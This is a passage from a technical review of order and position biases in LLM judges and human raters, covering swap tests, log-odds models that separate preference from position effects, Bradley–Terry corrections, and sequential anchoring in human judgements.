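*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some idea of how large this problem could be. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two strong answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, which implies that two runs chosen at random would disagree at most about a quarter of the time. Yagubyan randomized the order between runs, so this disagreement should already include some order effects as well as chance. The rate is still well below Mazur's median of 41.3%. However, Yagubyan's answers differed in style and structure, and chance may play a larger part when two stories differ by only a line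 or two.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of the 29 questions, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. If "A" meant whichever response came first, a judge with a steady preference for one response would choose A about half the time under random ordering, but the actual verdicts were much more stable than that. If "A" always meant the same response, the judge may simply have preferred that response.

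A preference for a label can similarly be mistaken for a preference for a position. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes a judge that tended to choose whichever option was labeled "(B)", and it took some work to distinguish this from a preference for the later option. Mazur used the same labels in both orders, so a model that favors the answer "1" looks the same as one that favors the first story. The verdict depends on the order in both cases, but changing the labels might fix only the preference for "1".

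Finally, all the pairs come from the same two editors, and 188 of the 193 are in a single general category of short stories. The results are good evidence about close comparisons between short pieces of fiction, but much weaker evidence about two answers to a coding question or two responses that differ in substance.

### Judges and tasks where position mattered less

A large evaluation with a related model found much less bias. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained versions of a Llama model on the preferences of different groups of people, then had GPT-5.2 rank five responses to each of 3,000 questions. Four of the responses came from different trained versions, and the fifth came from the untrained model. GPT-5.2 ranked each set five times, with the responses randomly reordered each time.

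If position had no effect, the response in each position would rank first 20% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, and the correlation between a response's position and its final rank was 0.047. An order effect this small would hardly alter a comparison of the five models, especially since the random order spreads it among them.

GPT-5.2 could still have changed its top choice often, because the slot averages can hide opposite effects on different questions, just as a first-shown rate can. Sana and colleagues also measured how often the five rankings agreed on the best response, correcting for chance agreement (Fleiss's kappa, 0.710). If each response came top about equally often, this corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%, so two rankings of the same five responses had different winners about 23% of the time, even with the judge's randomness at its lowest setting.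 Some of those changes may be due to order and some to variation that remained at that setting.

Judging a list of five is also a different task from judging a pair. When Shi and colleagues moved from pairs to lists of three, GPT-4o's position consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some decline was likely in any case, because to count as consistent a judge has to choose the same winner in three orders instead of two.

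*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) can be compared more directly with Mazur's results because it includes pairwise tests of several of the same models. In tests of 21 judges on MT-Bench, with each pair shown in both orders, the first response's win rate differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 was among the more biased judges on ordinary answers too, but these results give no reason to expect it to reverse its choice on two thirds of pairs.

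Other models were fairly steady on one dataset but more biased on another. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the steadiest judges of Mazur's stories, had the third-largest bias of the 21 models on MT-Bench, at 9.4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50% on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries from the SummEval benchmark, swapping the order produced 908 order-dependent results for Haiku. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the one shown first both times in just one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second slot on these summaries, by 273 to 27.

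Differences in the quality gap could explain why a judge is more biased on one set of pairs than on another, but they can't easily explain why one judge is more consistent than others on stories and less consistent on chatbot answers, or why GPT-4's bias changed direction between MT-Bench and DevBench. These tests also differ in the type of text, the prompt and how the judge gives its verdict, and any of these could matter. A low bias score on someone else's benchmark is therefore a poor reason to skip the swap test.

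In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable but biased judgments. Both had test–retest reliability above 0.95, but their first-response win rates were 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%, respectively.

### Would people flip as often?

Mazur's benchmark has no human comparison, so it can't show whether models are more sensitive to order than people are. Wang and colleagues had three people compare ChatGPT's answers with Vicuna-13B's, in random order. Each person matched the majority verdict 71.7% of the time on average, which suggests that many of the pairs were close. But Wang and colleagues don't break these results down by position.

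In the wine study from the last section, about 70% of people chose the first of two samples of the same wine, slightly more than the 64.3% average for models judging nearly identical stories. Tasting wine and reading fiction are very different tasks, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

An evaluator who has human comparisons in random order can calculate the first-shown rate without collecting new data, if the records include which response came first. The flip rate is harder to measure because the same person has to judge the same pair twice, and someone who remembers the first verdict may repeat it just to be consistent.

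## Separating a real preference from a position effect

A judge that changes its verdict when two responses swap positions may have no preference between them, or it may have a weak preference that the position effect overrides. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by treating each verdict as the sum of a preference and a bias toward one position, and estimating both.

### One pair, two numbers

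Call the responses A and B. The quality gap d is how strongly the judge prefers A apart from order, and it is negative if the judge prefers B. The position effect b is how strongly the judge favors the response shown first, and it is negative if the judge favors the second. Both are in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%. The model is:

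- log-odds of choosing A when A comes first = d + b
- log-odds of choosing A when A comes second = d − b

Suppose the judge slightly prefers A (d = 0.2) and favors the first slot more strongly (b = 0.6). When A comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.8 and it wins 69% of the time. When A comes second, its log-odds are −0.4 and it wins 40% of the time.

If the two runs of a swap test are independent, the judge picks the first slot both times in 41.3% of tests (0.69 × 0.60) and the second slot both times in 12.4% (0.31 × 0.40), so the verdict flips in about 54% of tests. The table gives the same calculation for other values. Its last column is the chance that two runs in the same order disagree, averaged over the two orders.

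| d | b | A wins when first | A wins when second | Flips after a swap | Changes on a same-order repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 40% | 54% | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 93% | 80% | 24% | 22% |

Random choice alone gives a 50% flip rate, so the evaluator needs the same-order repeat as a control. Even then the difference is small, because the flip rate exceeds the same-order rate by the square of the difference between A's two win rates. With d = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the win rates are 29 percentage points apart, but the flip rate is only about 8 points (0.29²) above the same-order rate. With d = 2, the win rates are 13 points apart and the flip rate is less than 2 points above the same-order rate. Comparing A's win rates in the two orders is a much more sensitive test than counting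 flips.

Very high flip rates are more informative. For a given b, flips are most common when d = 0. If GPT-5.4's verdicts follow this model, its 66.3% flip rate on Mazur's stories would therefore require a position effect of at least 1.3 in either direction.

### Working back from the win rates

The evaluator sees win rates and has to infer d and b. If A wins a share p₁ of runs when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second, adding and subtracting the two equations gives:

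- d = ½ [log-odds(p₁) + log-odds(p₂)]
- b = ½ [log-odds(p₁) − log-odds(p₂)]

Suppose A wins 69 of 100 runs when first and 40 of 100 when second. The log-odds are 0.80 and −0.41, so the preference d is about 0.20 and the position effect b is about 0.60. Each estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.29. These 200 runs establish the position effect but not a preference for A. The evaluator would need a little over 200 runs in each order to reduce the margin for d to 0.2.

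These formulas don't work when A wins all or none of the runs in either order, because the log-odds are then infinite. An evaluator who can see the probability the judge assigns to each answer can use it instead of a win rate and skip the repeated runs. But if the judge reasons before it answers, that probability depends on its reasoning in that run, so the evaluator still has to repeat the prompt.

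### Fragile preferences

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, make the same separation by changing the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0 a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. At temperature 1 it samples answers according to their probabilities. They show each pair equally often in both orders and classify the result:

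- **Robust preference:** the judge picks the same item in both orders at temperature 0, and picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
- **Fragile preference:** the judge's choice depends on the order at temperature 0, but one item wins more than half the runs at temperature 1.
- **Indifference:** the choice depends on the order at temperature 0, and each item wins half the runs at temperature 1.

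In their example, item a has a utility of 5, item b has a utility of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0 the judge picks a when a comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b comes first (5.3 against 5), so it looks indifferent. If uniform random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the utility of the item shown first, a wins 62.5% of the runs in which a comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the runs in which b comes first. Over both orders b wins 62.5% of the time, so the judge's preference for b becomes visible.

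In the gap model, a preference is robust when d is larger than b in absolute size, and fragile when d is nonzero but smaller than b in absolute size. The judge with d = 0.2 and b = 0.6 has a fragile preference, and the judge with d = 2 and b = 0.6 has a robust preference. Fragility therefore depends on both the position effect and the strength of the preference. If a new prompt cut b from 0.6 to 0.1, the same preference of 0.2 would become robust.

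When the judge answers in a single word, lowering the temperature is like multiplying both d and b by the same number. Halving the temperature doubles d from 0.2 to 0.4 and b from 0.6 to 1.2, and the flip rate rises from 54% to 63%. At temperature 0, this judge flips every time. For the judge with d = 2, the same changes in temperature lower the flip rate from 24% to 6% and then to zero. So turning off the randomness, which many evaluators do to make results repeatable, makes flips more common on some pairs and less common on others without changing any preference. Raising the temperature lets the evaluator observe the judge's underlying probabilities, but it doesn't improve the judge's preferences.

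Yin and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because an indifferent judge loses nothing by letting order decide, while a judge with a fragile preference may pick the item it considers worse. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because an evaluator can't prove that d is exactly zero, only that it is too small to detect with the runs available.

### Résumés and paint colors

Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the better of two paint colors for a child's room and the stronger of two résumés for a mechanical engineer, nurse, journalist or real estate agent. GPT-4o-mini had written the résumés at four levels of quality, and the colors also came in four tiers, from "Ideal" to "Harsh". The researchers later repeated the color test with a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

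The table shows how often each model picked the item shown first at temperature 1. Each percentage for colors comes from 100 comparisons, and each percentage for résumés comes from 192.

| Judge and task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colors | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colors | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colors | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
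| Claude 4 Sonnet, colors | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every model favored the first item when both were very good and the second when both were poor, but the point at which they switched varied by model. At temperature 0, the three original models picked the same slot at least 98% of the time in every color tier.

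That last figure is weak evidence of how often close pairs flip in general, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither color won consistently. They also used only one pair of colors per tier for each model, so a result for "Harsh" colors may be specific to the pair tested, such as black and hot pink. The résumé results rest on more pairs and agree with the color results, which makes the pattern more convincing. But the three original models date from 2024 and Claude 4 Sonnet from 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

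This shift resembles the human preference for the left of two attractive items and the right of two unattractive ones, although Yin and colleagues call it unique to language models. Hellström's weighting formula produces this reversal if the first item has the larger weight. Yin and colleagues suggest a related explanation, in which the model compares each option with a reference level from its training data.

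The test for fragile preferences used 600 comparisons for each of the 12 combinations of model and color tier. In eight of them, one color won significantly more often. The largest gaps were 65% to 35% for hot pink over burgundy (Llama 3 8B) and 64% to 36% for "Pale Linen" over "Oyster" (Claude 3 Haiku). For résumés, 5 of 12 tests were significant, and the largest gap was 66% to 34%. Chance alone should produce about one false positive in 24 tests, and five color results and four résumé results remain significant after a strict correction within each set of 12. So the models did have a preference in at least some of the pairs where their choice flipped with the order. In most of the other tests, they were close to indifferent.

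The preferences weren't necessarily about quality. Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor's résumé over Andrew Harris's in 82 of 128 trials, even though the design paired each name with both résumés. A preference for a name counts toward d, as any content bias does.

### From one pair to a ranking

An evaluator who compares many items usually wants one score for each. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, provides this. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains, it gives every item i a positive strength α_i and sets the chance that i beats j at α_i / (α_i + α_j). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If s is the logarithm of the strength, the model becomes:

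log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j

The quality gap d is now a difference between two scores, so the gaps must add up. If A is ahead of B by 0.2 and B is ahead of C by 0.2, A must be ahead of C by 0.4. Only differences matter, so evaluators usually fix the scale by making the scores sum to zero.

This version has no place for order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term that they trace to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977:

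log-odds that judge k picks i over j = s_ki − s_kj + b_k when i comes first, and s_ki − s_kj − b_k when i comes second

Each judge has its own scores and its own position effect. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a variation with a position term shared by all judges and a separate deviation for each judge. This can help when some judges have made too few comparisons for a reliable estimate on their own.

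### When scores and order can be told apart

If every pair appears in both orders, the evaluator can estimate b by comparing the results from the two orders. Evaluators often have only one order for each pair. Cai and colleagues show that one order can be enough, but the comparisons must form a chain that links all the items and include at least one closed loop in which the order effects don't cancel.

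Take three responses, and suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and A before C. The true gaps are 0.2 between A and B, 0.2 between B and C, and so 0.4 between A and C. With b = 0.6, the log-odds for the response shown first are:

1. A over B: 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8
2. B over C: 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8
3. A over C: 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

Without an order effect, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to the log-odds for A over C. Here the first two add up to 1.6, which is 0.6 more than the third. The sum includes the bonus for coming first twice, while the direct comparison of A and C includes it once, so the excess of 0.6 equals the bonus, b. Subtracting 0.6 from each line gives the true gaps.

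A loop of three comparisons always separates preference from position because an odd number of equal bonuses and penalties can't cancel, but in a loop of four they may. Suppose an evaluator compares two new models, A and B, with two older ones, C and D, and always puts the new model first. The loop from A to C to B to D and back to A then contains two bonuses and two penalties, which cancel. If the new models win more often than expected, they may be better or the judge may favor the first slot. Raising the scores of A and B by 0.6 and lowering the first-slot bonus b by 0.6 leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so more comparisons with the same arrangement won't help. Showing a single pair in the opposite order would be enough in principle, although a reliable estimate would take more reversed comparisons.

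Estimating b from a loop of three also relies more on the assumption that gaps add up. A judge might prefer A to B for its style and B to C for its accuracy, but find A and C about equal. These gaps don't add up, so the estimated position effect would include part of the mismatch. When the judge sees a pair in both orders, the estimate of b for that pair doesn't depend on any other pair.

Even a well-designed set of comparisons can't separate a response's quality from a judge's bias toward a feature of that response. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show this for verbosity in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. They built answers from true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was, and added empty elaboration to some. If a model of the judge includes both a freely estimated score for each answer and a bonus for elaboration, one can add any amount to the scores of all the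 elaborated answers, subtract it from the bonus, and get the same predictions. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about the correct split between the scores and the bonus. A position effect can be separated from quality because the same answer can appear in either slot.

An evaluator can also separate a real preference from a verbosity effect by comparing a short and an elaborated version of the same content, much as a swap test compares two orders, if the two versions are assumed to be equally good. Without this test, correcting for position may not improve the ranking much. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tried to find the five best of 30 answers using five judges that favored elaboration. A majority vote over both orders found 61% of them, the same share as a simple count of wins.

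### Testing the order term on real judges

DIAL estimates each judge's scores and position effect from model verdicts, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the preferences that the judges share. Cai and colleagues first tested it on simulated judges whose position effects they knew. One item in each pair came first 75% of the time. With 20,000 model comparisons, the typical error in the estimated position effect, b, was 0.039, compared with about 0.68 for methods that assume b is zero.

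They then had 21 models judge answers from three sets of human-labeled comparisons: MT-Bench, PandaLM, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers of competing models. The judges saw each pair in both orders and gave more than 410,000 verdicts. The fitted position effects differed in size and direction, and judges with larger effects generally changed their verdicts more often after a swap.

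For the main test of the order term, Cai and colleagues used the five judges whose verdicts changed most often on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2. They predicted human preferences on held-out comparisons under three conditions:

- The judges saw every pair in both orders.
- The judges saw every pair in its original order, but only 5% of the swapped copies remained.
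- The orders were equally lopsided, and eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time joined the panel.

When the orders were lopsided, a method that pooled all the verdicts and ignored order became much less accurate. Adding the artificial judges made that method even less accurate and also hurt a version of DIAL without the order term. The full version of DIAL remained stable on all three datasets.

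This is good evidence for modeling order when an evaluator has inherited lopsided data. It is weaker evidence that the model describes real judges, because the artificial judges follow it exactly. Each has no preference among the answers and a constant b of 2.2. Cai and colleagues also left out ties, which made up 6.6% of the verdicts on Chatbot Arena and 11.1% on PandaLM. They report that counting a tie as half a win led to the same general conclusions. Near-identical responses could produce many more ties, and a judge may call them more often in one order than in the other.

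In these tests the items are AI models, and each model's score reflects its answers to many prompts. The method can therefore show that a judge ranks one model above another after allowing for order, but detecting a fragile preference between two particular answers requires repeated runs on that pair.

### What averaging keeps and what it loses

Many evaluators skip the order term, ask for a verdict in both orders and average the results. *Who can we trust?* (2026), for example, makes the judge's probabilities symmetrical across the two orders before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. But Yin and colleagues write that averaging and randomizing can't reliably correct position bias.

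Their objection is right for a judge at temperature 0. If b is larger than d, the judge picks the first slot in both orders, so each response gets one vote. The average is then a tie whether the judge is indifferent or has a fragile preference, and repeating the prompt doesn't change the result. They are also right that a random order doesn't protect a single decision, because it only randomizes which candidate benefits.

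When the verdicts vary between runs, the objection is much weaker. Cai and colleagues prove that if b is the same in both orders, the averaged probability is above 50% exactly when d is above zero. Given enough runs, averaging therefore never reverses the judge's preference between two items. Yin and colleagues' own method relies on this fact. It runs the judge many times at temperature 1, using both orders equally often, and counts how often each item wins, so it also averages over orders, but across many runs instead of two fixed verdicts.

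Averaging does lose the size of the preference. Suppose d = 1 and b = 2:

1. When A comes first, the log-odds are 3 and A wins 95.3% of the time.
2. When A comes second, the log-odds are −1 and A wins 26.9% of the time.
3. The average is 61.1%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.45.

Without a position effect, A would win 73.1% of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, the correct gap.

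The distortion depends on the size of the gap, so dividing every result by the same number can't fix it. With b = 2, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.45 and a gap of 2 shrinks to 1.05. If A is ahead of B by 1 and B is ahead of C by 1, the averaged gaps add up to 0.90, but a direct comparison of A and C gives 1.05. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results exactly. The error is small when the position effect is modest, as in the first example, where d = 0.2, b = 0.6, and averaging the two orders gives log-odds of 0.18 instead of 0.2.

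Yin and colleagues' comparisons of male and female candidates show how averaging the two orders can mislead. On the best résumés, Claude 3 Haiku picked the woman 75.8% of the time when she came first and 66.4% when she came second, an average of 71%. On the second-best résumés, the figures were 29.7% and 96.9%, an average of 63%. The average was lower because the position effect changed from 0.23 toward the first slot to 2.15 toward the second, which pulled the average closer to 50%. There is no good evidence that the preference for women changed in either direction. The formulas above put it at 0.91 on the best résumés and 1.29 on the second-best, and the rise is within the margin of error. These estimates are approximate because they combine many pairs of names and résumés.

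The lost scale can change which of two systems wins overall. Suppose system X beats system Y by a gap of 1 on three prompts and loses by a gap of 3 on a fourth. With no position effect, X's expected win rate is 56%. With a position effect of b = 2, averaging over both orders gives X 61.1% on each of the first three prompts and 13.8% on the fourth, so its overall win rate is 49%. The average still favors the better system on each prompt, but Y now wins overall because the position effect shrinks small gaps more than large ones.

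*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a related problem in rankings that combine several judges. Some ranking methods estimate each judge's sensitivity, which is how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality, and give insensitive judges less influence. If the method ignores position, a judge with a position bias looks less sensitive than it is, even with balanced orders. For close pairs, the estimated sensitivity is about 1 − D² times the true value, where D is the difference between the judge's chances of picking the first and second slots when the responses are equally good. A judge that picks the first slot 90% of the time in such ties has D = 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value.

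They checked the formula on real judges by estimating the position effects on one set of prompts and the sensitivities on another. Across 15 judges, the observed shrinkage closely matched the prediction, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. On MT-Bench, Anthropic's claude-v1 ranked first until they added a position term, which moved GPT-4 to first, in agreement with human votes. This shows that a position term can change which model ranks first, but one example isn't strong evidence that it usually brings rankings closer to human opinion.

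Averaging also requires more runs when the position effect is large. To detect a gap of 0.2 at the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs about 380 runs if b is zero and about 920 if b is 2. With b = 2, the preferred response wins only 52.1% of the runs over both orders, instead of 55%. Modeling the order corrects the scale but recovers little of the lost information. If a judge always picks the first response, its verdicts contain no information about the responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came close to this in Liu and colleagues' data, choosing the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs.

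### Does a judge have one position effect?

All of these corrections are simplest if each judge has a single position effect b, but good evidence suggests that b varies with what is being judged. In Yin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini always picked the first of two excellent résumés and never picked the first of two weak ones. In Shi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 favored different positions on MT-Bench and DevBench.

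Claude Haiku 4.5, a more recent example, strongly favored the second slot on the news summaries in *BayesJudge*, but its estimated position effect was only 0.05 on the factual answers in Xu, Zeng and colleagues' experiment. That experiment also gave estimates of 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.95 for GPT-5.1 and −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat, but each comes from only three to five sets of answers.

A position effect that varies randomly between pairs does little harm to the estimated ranking. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose b differed from pair to pair, but fitted a single b to each judge. When the standard deviation between pairs rose from 0 to 1, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for the main version of DIAL. Using the human comparisons alone gave 0.89, and the version of DIAL without an order term did worse than the main version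 in the same simulations.

However, the simulation didn't cover a systematic pattern like the one in Yin and colleagues' results. If the opposite effects on good and bad pairs cancel out, the average b is close to zero, and a model with a single b corrects almost nothing.

Hellström's formula suggests a way to include such a pattern. With weights s₁ and s₂ for the two slots, it can be rearranged into two parts:

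- The preference is the difference between the two items multiplied by the average of s₁ and s₂.
- The position effect is (s₁ − s₂) multiplied by the distance between the pair's average quality and the reference level, plus any fixed bias toward a slot.

A constant b means that the two weights are equal. To allow for unequal weights, an evaluator can add a term to the Bradley–Terry model that makes b rise or fall with the pair's average score. This would capture a steady shift from one slot to the other as quality falls, but not a position effect that depends on the subject or the length of the responses. To check for those effects, the evaluator can estimate b separately for each kind of pair, if there are enough verdicts in both orders.

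When every pair is run repeatedly in both orders, each pair gives its own d and b, so evaluators do not need to assume a common b. But at 200 runs per order, a benchmark of 193 pairs would take more than 77,000 verdicts from each judge. Evaluators who want a ranking will therefore usually have to assume a common b, and should then check whether the fitted model predicts the first-shown rate for good pairs as well as for bad ones.

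## How earlier items change later judgements

Earlier responses can affect later scores even when a judge grades responses one at a time, with no first or second slot to favor. This can happen if a human judge remembers the earlier responses or a model judge still has them in its prompt.

An earlier item can raise or lower a later score. Suppose a middling answer to the kettle question deserves 5 out of 10 when judged alone. The table shows the score it might get just after a poor answer that scored 2 or an excellent one that scored 9. The one-point shifts are illustrative.

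| Effect | Direction of the shift | After the poor answer | After the excellent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Away from the earlier answer | 6 | 4 |
| Assimilation | Toward the earlier answer | 4 | 6 |
| Anchoring | Toward the earlier score | 4 | 6 |

Assimilation and anchoring look the same here because the better answer also had the higher score. An evaluator can separate them by showing the judge the earlier answer without its score, or the score without the answer. Contrast and anchoring can also cancel out. For example, an answer that would get a 5 on its own might look a point worse after an excellent answer, while the excellent answer's score of 9 pulls the next score up by a point. The judge then still gives a 5 and seems unaffected.

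### How people's scores shift over a sequence

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recounts the classic demonstration of anchoring, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. People estimated 25% when the wheel had shown 10, and 45% when it had shown 65. Although the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, each extra point on it raised the estimate by about 0.36 percentage points.

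*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites an estimate that performing one place later raised a figure skater's percentile by 2% on average. This doesn't show that a particular predecessor changed anyone's score. Research on court decisions and loan reviews is more direct, because each decision was negatively correlated with the ones before it. Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain this correlation. People expect even a short run of decisions to be mixed, so after approving two loans a reviewer may feel that a rejection is due, regardless of how good those loans were.

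Wang and Pananjady tested people on a task with right answers, because nobody knows the true quality of a skating performance or a loan application. Online workers saw circles of different sizes one at a time and placed each in one of ten bands, according to its rank in the whole set. They couldn't go back to earlier circles, and they earned a bonus for accurate answers.

In the first experiment, 240 workers judged five circles, and the researchers used every possible order. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, while the largest got somewhat higher ones. Workers seem to have avoided extreme scores at the start, when they didn't know what was coming.

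In another experiment, 25 workers saw the five smallest of ten circles and then the five largest, while another 25 saw the five largest twice. In the second half, the large circles averaged 8.99 out of 10 in the first group and 6.78 in the second. Most of this difference was expected, because workers were ranking each circle within the whole set their group saw, which made the correct averages about 8 and 5.5. The second group's scores are better evidence of bias, because its workers gave the same five circles an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, although the correct answers were the same.

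### A model of the shifting scale

Wang and Pananjady describe such a judge with a simple formula:

score = r / (t + 1) + random error

Here t is the item's place in the sequence and r is its rank among the items so far, with 1 as the worst. Without the random error, the first item always gets 1/2. The formula produces contrast, since the middling kettle answer in second place gets 2/3 after the poor answer but 1/3 after the excellent one.

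Wang and Pananjady prove that if all orders are equally likely, a judge minimizes the squared error by giving the t-th item a score of r / (t + 1), where r is its rank among the t items seen so far. This score estimates the item's final rank divided by the number of items plus one. After one item, the judge knows nothing about how it ranks, so the best guess is the middle of the scale. As the sequence grows, the score approaches the item's true percentile.

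These scores can still put the items in the wrong order. Suppose five items, ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), appear in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2:

| Place in sequence | True rank | Rank among items so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The last item gets the lowest score even though the first item is worse. When 50 workers saw circles in this order, 25 remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that contradicted this. These 16 workers still remembered the first circle but had changed how they used the scale.

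The correction works backwards from the scores:

1. Multiply each score by t + 1 to estimate the item's rank among the items so far.
2. Round to the nearest rank that is possible at that point, from 1 to t.
3. Insert the item into the ranking at that position, moving the better items up by one.

For the last item in the table, 0.33 × 6 is about 2, so the item goes into second place and the ranking is correct. This procedure finds the ranking whose predicted scores are closest to the actual ones (a least-squares estimate). Wang and Pananjady prove that no other method can do much better when scores follow the formula. In their simulations and on the circle data, the procedure often gave a better ranking than the raw scores.

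The formula leaves out anything the judge knew beforehand. Workers gave larger circles higher scores even when those circles came first, so they had some expectation of the range. Wang and Pananjady extend the model to allow for this.

The correction also needs precise scores, which is a problem when responses are nearly identical. At the 30th response, neighboring ranks are only about 0.03 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while the steps of a five-point scale are 0.25 apart, so a five-point score is too coarse to show which of two similar responses is better. The correction also assumes contrast, meaning that an excellent response lowers the next score. If the excellent response raises the next score instead, the correction will raise it even further.

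### Nearly identical moral cases

Assimilation does occur in the trolley problem, one of the most studied examples of near-identical prompts. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man.

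In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) found that order in earlier studies changed judgements of Switch, in which diverting a trolley saves five people but kills one, and had little effect on judgements of Push, in which someone is pushed into the trolley's path to save five. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) asked people to rate their agreement with such actions from −5 to 5. Agreement with Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which saving five people meant killing a healthy one. Order explained about 7% of the variation in those ratings. In a second set, which contained only trolley cases, order explained 13% of the variation for Switch but had no detectable effect on Push. In a 2008 study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people accepted Switch when it came first and 78% when it followed Push, while acceptance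 of Push was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

For their own experiment, Wiegmann and colleagues placed three intermediate cases between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only slightly from its neighbors. Fifty people rated from 1 to 6 whether someone should perform the action. Half started with Push and half with Switch. Another 100 people each rated a single case.

| Case | Judged alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
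|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

Starting with Push lowered the average rating for Switch by 1.4 points, nearly one standard deviation, and moved it from approval to disapproval. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 also rejected Switch at the end. Of the 17 who began by accepting Switch, only 6 went on to accept Push.

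Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people carry a judgement over from one case to another when the two seem alike in the ways that matter morally. This could explain why the shift was larger than in earlier studies, and it would make near-identical items especially prone to order effects. But they didn't test different degrees of similarity. The number of earlier rejections could also explain the larger shift, because Switch followed four cases that most people in that group had rejected, instead of the usual one or two.

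*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) is a much larger study that shows both cases more clearly. It tested 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy. Each person rated the action in Switch and in either Push or Drop, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The last column gives the difference in units of standard deviation (Cohen's d).

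| Case | Average when first | Average when second | Size of the shift (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Judgements of every case shifted toward the judgement of the case before it. Order therefore affects Push too, though only about a third as much as it affects Switch. With 25 people per order, Wiegmann and colleagues would have missed a shift as small as the one for Push about nine times in ten.

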